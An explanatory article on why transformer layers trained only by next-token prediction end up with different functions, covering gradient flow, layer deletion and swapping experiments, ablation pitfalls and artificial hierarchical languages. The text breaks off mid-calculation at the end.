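# How next-token pretraining gives transformer layers different functions that no one assigned

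## How one training loss reaches every layer

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of it. ChatGPT and Claude both run on models of this kind. The model has a stack of layers that all perform the same operations in the same order and have the same number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. The small version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 7,087,872 parameters each (Boué, 2025, *Deep learning for pedestrians*). In pretraining, the long first phase of training on raw text, one measure of how badly the model predicted the next piece of text drives every change to every weight.

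Standard training gives every layer the same architecture, parameter budget and number of optimisation steps, as *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) notes. It doesn't assign one layer to handle grammar or another to pick the word. Yet trained layers differ in what they compute and in how much harm removing them does. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the general situation in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The survey also recounts an earlier example from image recognition, where Zeiler and Fergus showed in 2014 that the early layers of a network called AlexNet detected edges and the deeper ones responded to more complex patterns.

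### From text to prediction

A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with a whole number. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An embedding table gives each token a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in small GPT-2. The model adds a second vector for the token's position in the text. The result, h_0, is the starting value of the residual stream, which holds one vector per token position. Every layer adds its output to this stream.

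A layer, also called a block, has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network, or MLP. Attention moves information between positions. It computes three shorter vectors from the vector at each position, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and a function called softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. The output at that position is the weighted average of the values. A mask blocks later positions because they contain the tokens the model is trained to predict. Each layer runs several of these attention "heads" side by side. The MLP processes each position separately. It expands the vector to four times its length, applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry, and contracts the result to the original length.

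Both parts add to the stream and leave what was already there in place. With f_l standing for everything that layer l adds, the whole stack follows one rule:

h_(l+1) = h_l + f_l(h_l)

Applying the rule from bottom to top gives a last vector equal to the embedding plus the sum of all the layers' contributions. Each layer's contribution still depends on those of the layers below it, because the input to f_l contains everything they added.

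Many modern models, including Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3, use a design called pre-norm. Before each part of a layer computes, a normalisation step rescales its input to a standard size. *SPARKLING* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) writes the update as h ← h + f(Norm(h)), where h is the stream and f is that part of the layer. Only the input to f is rescaled, so the stream can grow from layer to layer, which affects how much a deep layer can change it.

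After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at each position into one score per vocabulary token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

### One error, carried backwards

The correct answer at each position is the token that comes next in the text, so no one has to label anything. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, averaged over positions. A probability of 0.25 for the right token gives a loss of 1.39 at that position, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11.

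Boué shows that the derivative of this loss with respect to each token's score is the prediction error, meaning the predicted probability minus the true value. The true value is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.25, the error on that token's score is −0.75. For every other token, the error is the probability the model gave it.

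Backpropagation uses this error to compute a gradient for every weight in the model, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. It applies the chain rule layer by layer, from the last layer to the first. An optimiser then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats on new text.

Number the layers from 0 to N−1, so that h_N is the last vector, and let θ_l be the weights of layer l. The gradient for those weights is a product of three things:

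gradient for layer l = (error at the output) × (effect of all later layers) × (term set by the layer's own input)

In symbols, with J_k for the derivative of f_k with respect to its input and I for the identity matrix, which changes nothing:

∂Loss/∂θ_l = ∂Loss/∂h_N · (I + J_(N−1)) ⋯ (I + J_(l+1)) · ∂f_l(h_l)/∂θ_l

The error at the output is the same for every layer. This error is the difference between the model's prediction and the actual next token, backpropagated through the unembedding and the final normalisation.

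Later layers affect the gradient differently at every depth, because the product contains one bracket for each layer above l. The gradient that reaches the bottom layer has passed through all the others. The top layer has no layers above it, so its product is the identity, as *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) points out. The brackets are ordinary matrices that a researcher can compute. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) reports 1,000 of them per layer for models of the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, each 4,096 by 4,096 in Llama and OLMo. That calculation used one token at a time, so it leaves out interactions between positions.

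A layer's input, h_l, changes with depth because it includes the outputs of all the layers below. For a plain weight matrix, the gradient is the matrix's input multiplied by the error passed back from above.

In a pre-norm model, multiplying out the brackets gives one term that is I alone, so part of the error reaches layer l without any factor from the layers in between. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) proves this, and also that no such term exists in the older post-norm design, which normalises the stream itself after each addition. For post-norm models, *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) had already found a term in the estimated gradient that shrinks exponentially with the number of layers above. Every layer in a pre-norm model therefore gets the same basic error plus corrections that depend on the layers above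 it. These corrections can cancel the direct term, so its presence does not guarantee a gradient of any particular size. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) notes that the gradient reaching one part of a layer can vanish even where that part's output still varies with its input.

### Two equal layers come apart

A model small enough for a pocket calculator shows what these factors do to layers that start out identical. Let the stream be a single number and give each layer a single weight:

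h1 = h0 + w1 tanh(h0)

h2 = h1 + w2 tanh(h1)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that flattens towards 1 for large inputs. With h0 = 1 and w1 = w2 = 0.5, h1 ≈ 1.381 and h2 ≈ 1.821. The output error multiplies both gradients equally, so only the other two factors affect the comparison. The table also includes a linear version, h1 = (1 + w1)h0 and h2 = (1 + w2)h1, with the same starting values.

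| Version and weight | Effect of later layers | Own input term | Derivative of h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, w1 | 1.112 | 0.762 | 0.847 |
| tanh, w2 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| linear, w1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| linear, w2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the tanh version, the first layer's gradient has the smaller input term, and the factor from the layer above offsets only part of the difference. Suppose the target for h2 is 2, the loss is half the squared distance from it, and the step size is 0.1. After one update, w1 is 0.5151 and w2 is 0.5157. The gap is tiny, but the two layers now compute different functions, and the next update starts from these unequal weights.

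In the linear version, both factors also differ between the layers, but their products are equal because h2 = (1 + w1)(1 + w2)h0, which doesn't change when the two weights are swapped. Equal weights therefore get equal gradients and stay equal throughout training. In the tanh version, swapping two unequal weights generally changes the output because the order of the layers matters.

The linear tie comes from using single numbers as weights. In a real model the weights are matrices, and the product of matrices depends on their order, so even linear layers would usually receive different updates.

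Layers start out different because training begins from random weights, but those differences vary from run to run. Random weights alone therefore cannot explain why the same kind of layer would appear at the same depth across runs. A layer's position can contribute to that consistency, because the bottom layer has the whole stack above it in every run.

### Copies side by side and copies end to end

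By contrast, two neurons in the feed-forward part of the same layer receive equal gradients if their incoming and outgoing weights are identical, because they have the same input and receive the same error from above. Yu and colleagues show this for a layer whose width is doubled by copying its neurons. With input x and error g, the gradient is the outer product of g and x for both the original neurons and their copies. The layer therefore has twice as many neurons but no new function, which they call a "symmetry lock".

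Yu and colleagues doubled the inner width of the feed-forward parts of a 2.5-billion-parameter model halfway through a 200-billion-token training run. The optimiser keeps running averages of past gradients for each weight, and the outcome depended on how they handled these averages. When they duplicated the averages along with the neurons, or erased all of them, the model recovered slowly and ended with a higher loss. Erasing the averages for only the new neurons was enough to make the copies diverge from the originals.

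Rounding noise can also break the tie between identical features. In *Beyond Signal Propagation*, Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020) built an image classifier in which all the features within a layer start out identical, and trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. A fully deterministic run reached 24.79% accuracy. With ordinary graphics-card arithmetic, where rounding varies with the order of the additions, the same network reached 95.37%, almost matching the 95.40% from a random start. In a second design, with 13 layers that began by averaging all their features together, accuracy stayed near 30% despite the rounding noise. These were convolutional image networks, so the figures may not carry over to transformers, though the algebra of the tie does.

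Identical layers stacked one above the other can diverge without such an accident. *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (2025) describes a GPT-2 model that gained layers during training. Copying all the existing layers worked better than repeating only the last one, and it hardly mattered whether the copies went on top as a second stack or next to their originals. In *UpLoop* (2026), Liang, Zhang and colleagues grew a model to 16 layers in a similar way and also copied the optimiser's averages, one of the treatments that keep copied neurons identical. The copied layers still diverged. By the end of training, the average cosine similarity (a measure of alignment that is 1 for identical weights) had fallen to 0.383 between copies of the same layer, compared with 0.024 for the other pairs. Rounding noise may have contributed, but the gradient formula already gives the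 copies different updates at the first step.

### What it means for a layer to do something

Layers can have different weights without having different roles. For example, reordering the neurons in the feed-forward part of a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, makes the new weights look unrelated to the old ones but leaves the output exactly the same. Identical weights can also serve different functions at different depths because they receive different inputs.

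To compare what the layers do, which the cosine alone could not show, Liang and colleagues replaced what one layer adds to the stream with what another layer would have added, given the same input and rescaled to the same size. In their 370-million-parameter model, which had a loss of 2.74, swaps between layers copied from the same original raised the loss by 0.029 for attention and 0.055 for the feed-forward part. Swaps between layers copied from different originals raised it by 0.099 and 0.098. The copies of a layer had therefore kept some, but not all, of their common function.

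A layer role is a consistent difference between layers in what they compute or in what depends on them. That still leaves room for confusion, because "this layer does X" can mean any of the following:

- X is readable at this layer. An observer can recover X from its activations, the numbers that the model computes there.
- The output depends on this layer for X. Disturb the layer, and the model's behaviour on X changes.
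- Only this layer can do X. No other layer could take the job over.

Most of the evidence comes from four tools.

- A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train to recover a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a layer's activations. High accuracy shows that the property is readable there by simple arithmetic.
- The logit lens applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist. The scores show which next token the stream already favours at that depth.
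- Ablation removes a component, or puts a blank such as zero in place of its output, and lets the rest of the model run. The change in the output measures how much the model depends on that component.
- A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few active features out of a very large number. Many of these features correspond to one recognisable concept, whereas single neurons often respond to several unrelated ones.

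Researchers can easily run probes at every layer and plot accuracy against depth, but the curve shows only what information is readable at each layer, not what the layer does. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) uses probes this way and makes no causal claims from them, since high accuracy does not entail that the model uses the information. The logit lens has a similar limit. Researchers have used it to show that predictions take shape gradually across depth, as *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) recounts. But the residual stream keeps what earlier layers added, so an earlier layer may have added a token that is visible at layer 8.

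How accurately a probe can read information from a layer doesn't show how much the model's answer depends on that information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects in an image. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the positions that held the objects, yet replacing those activations with ones from another image no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement flipped the answer, though probes found little information about the count there, so a study using only probes would have located the counting in the wrong layers.

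Work on language tasks suggests the same thing. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examined small transformers that had learned to match brackets. Nesting depth, distance and the most recent open bracket could all be read from their activations, but this did not establish which of them the models used. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to decompose a probe for true and false statements into features, then ablated those features. The features most aligned with the probe were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's answers.

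Exclusiveness is harder to establish than either. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal: researchers found a direction in the residual stream that makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request, but this doesn't show that the model represents refusal only there. Ablation can also mislead. If two layers can each supply X, removing either one may change nothing, even though the model needs at least one of them. Swapping layers is closer to the right test because it checks whether another layer can do the same job. But it tests only the finished model, so it doesn't show whether a different layer could have learned the job.

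### Where a role can come from

A designer can assign a role to a layer, for example by adding a second loss at layer 6 that trains that layer to mark parts of speech. Plain next-token pretraining has no such layer-specific loss.

Design choices can also imply roles that no one specified. The bottom layer receives only token and position vectors, so any use of context has to begin with its attention. The top layer's output goes directly to the unembedding. Boué shows that one attention layer relates tokens in pairs, while two in sequence relate three at a time, so some combinations are possible only from the second layer up. Many models also use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which encourages consistency between the representations at the two ends of the stack. In small GPT-2, sharing the matrix also saves about 39 million of 163 million parameters.

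Whatever the architecture doesn't fix about a layer's role has to be learned from data. The architecture allows many divisions of labour between layers, and the training text makes some more likely than others. Changing the text while keeping the architecture fixed should therefore change the roles. A role that appears whatever the text, or that is present before training, probably comes from the architecture.

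Both the architecture and training can shape a single layer's role. Because the top layer feeds the unembedding, its output has to be in a form the unembedding can use. Training determines whether the layer mainly raises the score of the most likely token or lowers the scores of competing tokens. Calling such a role emergent means that training produced it and no one specified it layer by layer, though the design may still have narrowed the options considerably.

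## Deleting and swapping layers in trained models

The most direct way to find out how much a trained model depends on a layer is to remove the layer and run the rest. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) removed each layer in turn from eight models, without retraining them. Four were the published sizes of GPT-2, with 12, 24, 36 and 48 layers. The other four came from Pythia, a family of open research models, and had 24 or 32 layers. They tested the models on a million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text.

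They also exchanged each layer with its neighbour. Suppose h is the stream that arrives at layer 3. After layers 3 and 4, the stream is:

- in the original model: h + f_3(h) + f_4(h + f_3(h))
- with layer 3 deleted: h + f_4(h)
- with layers 3 and 4 swapped: h + f_4(h) + f_3(h + f_4(h))

Deleting layer 3 removes its contribution and changes the input to layer 4. When you swap two layers, both still contribute, but each computes its contribution from a kind of input it never received in training.

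To measure the damage, Lad and colleagues counted how often the altered model still ranked the same token first as the original. They also computed the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and altered models' output probabilities, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. If the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the altered one gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.23, even though the top token is the same.

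The models kept 72 to 95% of their original top-1 accuracy, but the damage depended heavily on depth. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model. The broken models spread probability thinly over many tokens (very high entropy) rather than repeating one token. In some models, swapping the last two layers had a similar effect, while the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. In the middle, deleting a layer did little harm, and swapping two layers did even less. A middle layer's contribution must therefore still be useful when the model computes it one step late.

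The residual stream helps explain this tolerance. If f_3(h) is small compared with h, adding it hardly changes the input to layer 4, so the swapped result stays close to the original. Lad and colleagues suspect that order matters more near the start and end of the network because the layers there change the stream the most.

### The four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues then compared the activations of different layers on the same text and found blocks of neighbouring layers with similar activations. Neighbouring layers would be somewhat similar even in an untrained network, because each layer passes its input on and adds to it. But the blocks roughly matched the pattern of damage, and the researchers proposed that a language model works in four stages. They looked for evidence of this in 16 models, adding three of Microsoft's Phi models, three Qwen 2.5 models and two Llama 3.2 models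 to the original eight.

| Stage | Proposed function | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join the tokens of a word or name | Attention to the previous five tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up features of meaning from the context | Accuracy of a linear probe for word sense |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn those features into candidate next tokens | Logit lens; number of neurons that promote tokens |
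| Residual sharpening | Remove what does not help the prediction | Number of neurons that suppress tokens; size of the MLP output |

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "detokenization" to work on a model whose tokeniser split the word "Libertarian" into "Libert" and "arian". The model had neurons that responded to the whole word. The later steps below continue this example but are hypothetical.

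At the position of "arian", the stream starts with a vector for those five letters, which could end many other words. Attention has to bring in "Libert" from the previous position. If early layers combine tokens in this way, they should attend mostly to nearby tokens. Lad and colleagues found that they do, and that this preference weakens in deeper layers. They also tested four-token words, such as "refurbishments". In one attention head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B, the last token of the word attended most strongly to the first. The same head showed no such pattern when the final four tokens did not form a word.

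Even after the pieces of a word are combined, its meaning can be ambiguous. "Libertarian", for example, can mean someone who wants a smaller state or someone who believes in free will. Lad and colleagues took pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "bank" in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank", and trained a linear probe at each layer to judge whether the word had the same meaning in both. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. Where the probe did best, the logit lens still showed high entropy, so the stream held readable information about meaning before it pointed to any particular next token. As with any probe, this does not show that later layers use the information.

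In the second half of the model, the stream at "arian" would begin to favour continuations such as "Party" or "candidate". Lad and colleagues looked for the neurons responsible by examining weights. When a neuron in an MLP activates, it adds a multiple of a fixed vector, w_out, to the stream. Multiplying that vector by the unembedding matrix W_U gives the neuron's direct effect on the score of every token in the vocabulary:

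direct effect = W_U · w_out

A "prediction neuron" strongly raises the scores of a few tokens and has little effect on the rest. Its effects have high kurtosis (a few extreme values) and positive skew (the extremes are positive). A "suppression neuron" also has high kurtosis, but its skew is negative, so it strongly lowers the scores of a few tokens. Prediction neurons began to appear around the midpoint of the models and were densest at about 85% of the depth. The logit lens distribution moved towards the final output fastest where the number of prediction neurons was rising.

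This calculation leaves out a neuron's effects through later layers. Neurons near the top of the stack have few later layers to act through, while neurons near the bottom can affect the prediction by many indirect routes. The neurons it identifies are therefore concentrated in the second half partly because the unembedding comes after the last layer.

The word "ensembling" in the stage's name refers to neurons acting together. In GPT-2 XL, Lad and colleagues picked 32 prediction and suppression neurons connected with the ending "-ing" and trained probes to predict from their activations whether the next token would end that way. Probes on single suppression neurons were about as accurate as the model. Probes on groups of prediction neurons were more accurate than those on any individual neuron, and sometimes more accurate than the model. The comparison with the model slightly favors the probes,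 which were trained only for this yes-or-no question, while the model had to choose from its whole vocabulary.

In the last tenth of the layers, prediction neurons become rarer and suppression neurons outnumber them. MLP outputs are also largest there. In the example, these layers might suppress words that fit the grammar after "Libertarian" but not the sentence. In some Pythia models, though, entropy rises again in the final layers instead of sharpening the prediction, so the model ends up less confident than it was a few layers earlier. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) similarly reports late MLP layers that lower the score of the most likely token.

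In most of the models, the balance shifts from attention in early layers to MLPs in late ones, but in GPT-2 the attention output jumps again at the very end. Lad and colleagues speculate that this happens because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, but they did not train a GPT-2 with separate matrices to test this.

The measurements do not mark sharp boundaries between the stages. Heads that join word pieces are more common in the first half of the model but do not stop at a particular layer, and prediction and suppression neurons overlap for much of the second half. The NeurIPS version of *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) replaced "framework" with "hypothesis" in the abstract. "Hypothesis" is a fair description because the four measurements agree on a rough order of the stages by depth but measure different things, and only deletion and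 swapping test whether the output depends on a layer.

### Detokenization in the first layer's weights

Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding and say that it depends only on the current token. That can't be quite right, because the layer contains attention. Kamoda and colleagues found, without running the model on any text, that small GPT-2 already begins joining word pieces in this layer.

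The method works because the input to the first layer is so simple, just a token vector plus a position vector. The attention score between two positions can therefore be multiplied out into six terms, some of which depend only on the tokens and some only on the positions. With e_i for the vector of the current token, e_j for that of an earlier one, W for a head's combined query and key weights, and σ_i and σ_j for the scaling by the normalisation step, the term that compares the two tokens is:

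e_i · W · e_j / (σ_i σ_j)

Kamoda and colleagues computed this term for every possible earlier token. For the current token "iens", "sap" and "Al" scored highest in head 7, forming "sapiens" and "Aliens". GPT-2's tokeniser splits "Libertarian" into "Liber" and "tarian", one letter earlier than in the example above. For "tarian", "Liber" scored highest in head 4.

To check how general this was, they tested whether high scores identify pairs of tokens that are common in a large web corpus. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, head 7 reached 0.88 and head 1 reached 0.40. Head 1 gives its highest scores to tokens identical to the current one, which doesn't help join different pieces. So heads within a single layer also learn to do different things, even though they share the same loss.

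GPT-2 learns its position vectors from scratch, so it starts training with no built-in preference for nearby tokens. Kamoda and colleagues found that the learned vectors favour nearby positions. Training therefore produced the local attention in GPT-2 that Lad and colleagues use as a sign of the first stage. Many newer models use position methods with parameters fixed in advance, which can favour nearby tokens before training starts, so local attention in those models is weaker evidence of a learned role.

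On real text, head 7 behaved as predicted from its weights, while head 1 attended mostly to its own position because the match between identical tokens outweighed everything else. The analysis covers only one layer of one small model. Kamoda and colleagues also have not worked out how the model switches off the joining step of detokenization when a word is already a single token and does not need joining to its neighbour.

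### Easy tokens and hard tokens

The stage measurements average over many tokens, and Lad and colleagues warn that this can hide what happens to particular kinds of token. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) measured different kinds separately with a tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that first passes the stream through a learned linear map, because intermediate layers may hold information in a different format from the last one. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it closer to layer 20.

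Part of the early success with determiners must come from guessing common words, which is the best strategy when there is little context to go on and is sometimes right. After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, one of the ten most frequent tokens ranked first in more than 75% of cases, although those tokens made up only about a third of the final predictions. Almost 80% of these early top-ranked tokens no longer ranked first at the final layer. So ranking "the" first at layer 5 does not mean that the model has worked out that it comes next.

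The lens itself could be producing the guess, because a map trained to imitate the final output will favour frequent tokens whenever the residual stream contains little information about that output. Gupta and colleagues checked for this by training their own lens with a thousand times fewer updates for the most frequent token, but that token still dominated the early ranks.

Frequency is a weaker explanation for factual answers of several tokens. For answers like "New York City", the first token reached the top rank around layer 27 of Pythia 6.9B, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Once "New York" is in the text, "City" is easy to predict. The same kind of token can therefore become readable at very different layers, depending on how much of the answer is already in the text. Lad and colleagues place the start of prediction at the midpoint, but this is an average over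 cases that differ a lot.

Gupta and colleagues also ran a test without the lens. They took activations from a model that was judging whether a text was positive or negative and copied them, at the same layer, into a run on a multiple-choice question. When they copied activations in the early layers, the model still answered with a letter from A to D, but when they did so in later layers, it answered "positive" or "negative". By that depth, the copied activations determined which set of answers the model chose from.

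### Rearranging the middle layers

Lad and colleagues moved layers by one place and, in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, looked at what a moved layer adds to the residual stream. In the feature engineering region, an MLP that ran one place early produced an output closer to that of the layer normally in that place than to its own usual output. In the second half of the network, moved MLPs kept producing their usual output, which had little in common with that of their neighbours. The middle MLPs are therefore more interchangeable than the later ones, at least between adjacent positions.

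Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, rearranged many layers at once, mainly in the 32-layer Llama 2 7B and in BERT-Large, a 24-layer model that reads text in both directions. They left the outer layers alone and did one of several things to the middle ones:

- skipped them
- ran them in reverse or random order
- ran them in parallel on the same input and averaged the results
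- replaced all of them with copies of the central layer

Running the middle layers in random or reverse order did less harm than skipping them. Running them in parallel also did less harm than skipping them, but more than reversing their order. So the middle layers contribute something even when none of them receives its usual input. Feeding the averaged result back through the parallel layers several times helped further, and the best number of passes was roughly proportional to the number of parallel layers. This may be partly because averaging over M layers cuts each layer's contribution to 1/M of its normal size, and extra passes make up the difference.

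Order mattered most for mathematics. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell much faster than scores on tests of common sense. In one example, the parallel version of Llama 2 set out the right calculations for a shopping bill but miscalculated 3 × 16.50 as 50.50. Multi-step arithmetic may require one layer to use another's result, which it cannot do if all the layers run at once. Lad and colleagues' test on ordinary text would largely miss this dependence, because few tokens in the Pile require arithmetic.

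Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2, but rearranging layers, especially changing their order, harmed Pythia 6.9B more. Lad and colleagues also found differences between GPT-2 and Pythia but could not identify the cause. They mention three possible causes: dropout (randomly switching off activations during training), the number of layers, and Pythia's use of attention and MLP in parallel within each layer.

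Replacing the middle layers with copies of the central one did the most damage, and Llama 2 soon did no better than guessing. Sun and colleagues concluded that the middle layers perform different functions. But skipping those layers removes the same functions and does much less harm, which makes that conclusion less secure. The extra damage must come from what the copies add. Their measurements support this, since repeating the central layer pushed the residual stream away from the range of values that the middle layers share, and its variance rose sharply in the last two layers. The better evidence for different functions is that running all the middle layers in the wrong order works better than skipping them.

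### What damage and its absence can mean

In every deletion experiment, the harm can come from two sources, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls "deletion" and "spoofing". Deletion removes information that later layers need. Spoofing gives later layers a value that is misleading, or that conflicts with the rest of the residual stream in a way that never occurred in training. Only harm from deletion shows that the component was doing something useful for the input being tested.

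To separate the two, Li and Janson replaced a component's output with the constant that does the least harm. With A for the component and a for a constant put in place of its output, they chose:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average difference between the ablated model's predictions and the original's

Neither zero nor the best constant, a*, carries any information about the input, so any extra harm from using zero must be spoofing. Li and Janson compared the two in small GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median attention head or MLP, the best constant caused 11.1% of the damage that zero did. Replacing the output with its average did less damage than zero, but three times as much as the best constant.

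Lad and colleagues replaced every deleted layer's output with zero so that deletions would be comparable with swaps. Li and Janson's figure comes from single components on one task and may not hold for whole layers, but it shows how large the excess can be. This matters most for the first layer. Lad and colleagues say that removing it gives the rest of the network inputs unlike its usual ones. The layer may do indispensable work on each token, or it may partly bring the stream into a form that all later layers rely on, whatever the text. Either would make deleting it catastrophic. Replacing the layer's output with a fitted constant would help distinguish these possibilities, since a constant can supply the usual form but not the work on individual tokens.

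Deleting a layer in the middle of the stack can lead to the opposite error, understating the layer's importance, because other layers may make up for its absence. *The Hydra Effect* found that when one attention layer was ablated, another layer changed its output to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so the compensation does not depend on training with missing parts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same behaviour across several model families when single attention heads were ablated on ordinary training text. The repair was incomplete and varied widely between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect.

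Some of this repair happens without any other component taking over the job. Rushing and Nanda trace part of it to the normalisation step before the unembedding. Suppose the stream has a length of 10, with 6 units in the direction that raises the right token's score and 8 at right angles to it. After scaling to length 1, the useful part is 0.6. If ablation removes 3 of the 6 useful units, the length falls to about 8.5 and the useful part after scaling is 0.35. The useful part therefore drops by 41% instead of 50%, even though every other component's output is unchanged.

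Rushing and Nanda also found a small number of neurons that normally cancel part of what a head writes. When the head is removed, these neurons have less to cancel, so their effect shrinks. In both cases, the head was contributing more than a small loss in performance suggests.

When removing a middle layer does little damage, the layer may do little, it may do work similar to that of other layers, or the rest of the model may partly compensate for its loss. Removing many layers together leaves fewer to compensate. When Sun and colleagues skipped more and more of the middle layers of Llama 2, scores declined gradually at first and then substantially, so the model needs the middle as a whole even if it can do without most of those layers one at a time.

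### Teaching a model a language through a few layers

Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on narrower data, gives a different kind of evidence because it leaves every layer in place. Salim, Ku and Pao (2026), in *Positional Cognitive Specialization*, taught Llama 2 7B Javanese and Sundanese using 52,000 machine-translated instructions. In one test they trained only eight of the 32 layers and varied which eight. Training the first four and last four layers brought word translation close to the level of a fully tuned model. The results got worse as they moved the two groups inwards, and when they trained the eight central layers, the model scored about as badly as one with no training in the language.

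In their main experiments, Salim and colleagues trained progressively more layers, starting from the front, the rear or both ends. For translation into the new language, training the last ten layers gave high accuracy, while training the first ten gave no improvement. For translation out of the new language, the early layers mattered, and training from the rear helped very little until it reached them. These results fit the broad idea that layers near the input turn tokens into meanings and layers near the output turn meanings back into tokens, but they provide less evidence about the four separate stages.

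When Salim and colleagues trained layers from the front, they also trained the embedding table, and when they trained from the rear, they also trained the output matrix, so some of the difference between the two directions may come from those matrices. They used a single random seed, and both languages belong to the same family. The pattern did hold when they switched to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

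The central layers may still contribute to translation despite their failure. Llama 2 already has the concepts behind most everyday words, so a new language mainly requires learning to map its words to those concepts and back. If the central layers handle meaning in a form that different languages share, they can process the new language without retraining. Salim and colleagues suggest that these layers may matter more for learning mathematics or reasoning, but they did not test this.

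## Training on an artificial language whose hierarchy is known

Deleting and swapping layers shows what a finished model depends on, but not why training put a function at a particular depth. One possible reason is that the training text has structure at several scales, from word pieces to paragraphs. This is hard to test on real text because nobody has a full list of its structure. Some researchers therefore make up a language, train a transformer on it and check which layer represents which part of the known structure.

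### Sentences that grow from a tree

The Random Hierarchy Model is a family of artificial languages with a known hierarchy. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) uses it to study how a network learns to predict the last token of a sentence from the tokens before it. Each sentence starts as a single symbol, the root. A rule replaces the root with a pair of symbols on the level below, further rules replace each of those with another pair, and so on down to the tokens, which are all the network receives.

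The experimenter chooses the number of levels, the number of different symbols on each level (v) and the number of rules for each symbol (m). A random draw then fixes the rules for the whole language. Each time a symbol expands, it uses one of its m rules, chosen with equal probability. No two symbols can produce the same pair, so a pair always identifies its parent, the symbol directly above it.

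A small version has two levels, v = 3 and m = 2:

- The root X becomes AB or BC, Y becomes BA or CB, and Z becomes AC or CA.
- A becomes ab or ca, B becomes bc or aa, and C becomes cb or bb.

Starting from X, a sentence could grow to AB and then to "abaa". Suppose a network has read "aba" and has to predict the last token. Its success depends on how much of the structure it has learned:

| What the network uses | Possible last tokens after "aba" | Average loss over all sentences |
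|---|---|---|
| Token frequencies only | a, b or c | 1.01 |
| The third token | a or b, equally likely | 0.69 |
| The third token and the parent of the first pair | a | 0.35 |

The first pair, "ab", comes from A. The third token, a, can only begin "ab", which comes from A, or "aa", which comes from B. In this language the root never produces the same symbol twice, so the second pair must come from B, and the last token must be a. Some other sentences stay ambiguous, so the average loss doesn't reach zero.

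A network could also memorise what tends to follow "ab" without representing its parent, A. But "ca" comes from A too and has the same consequences for the last token, so a network that represents the parent can treat the two pairs alike. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, call such pairs synonyms. A network could easily memorise all 24 sentences of the small language, but a language with five levels, v = 32 and m = 8 has about 3 × 10^29 sentences, too many to memorise.

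Nobody has to label the parents, because the token counts carry information about them. The last token is b in half of the sentences that start with "ab" or "ca", in three quarters of those that start with "bc" or "aa", and in a quarter of those that start with "cb" or "bb". The prediction errors that drive gradient descent depend on these frequencies, even though gradient descent doesn't count pairs explicitly.

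### Learning in steps

In a deeper tree, two tokens may share a parent, only a grandparent, or only some higher ancestor. The higher that ancestor, the more random rule choices lie between the two tokens, and the less one of them reveals about the other. Let ℓ be the level of their lowest common ancestor, where level 1 is directly above the tokens. Cagnetta and Wyart measure how far the frequency of two tokens occurring together departs from chance. Its typical size is:

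C_ℓ ≈ √[(1 − m/v) / (v³ m^(2ℓ−1))]

Any finite training set also contains coincidences. With P sentences, they produce noise of about 1/√(v²P), and a network can learn from a correlation only when it stands out from this noise. Setting the two quantities equal gives the number of sentences needed:

P_ℓ = v m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − m/v)

For v = 32 and m = 8, this gives:

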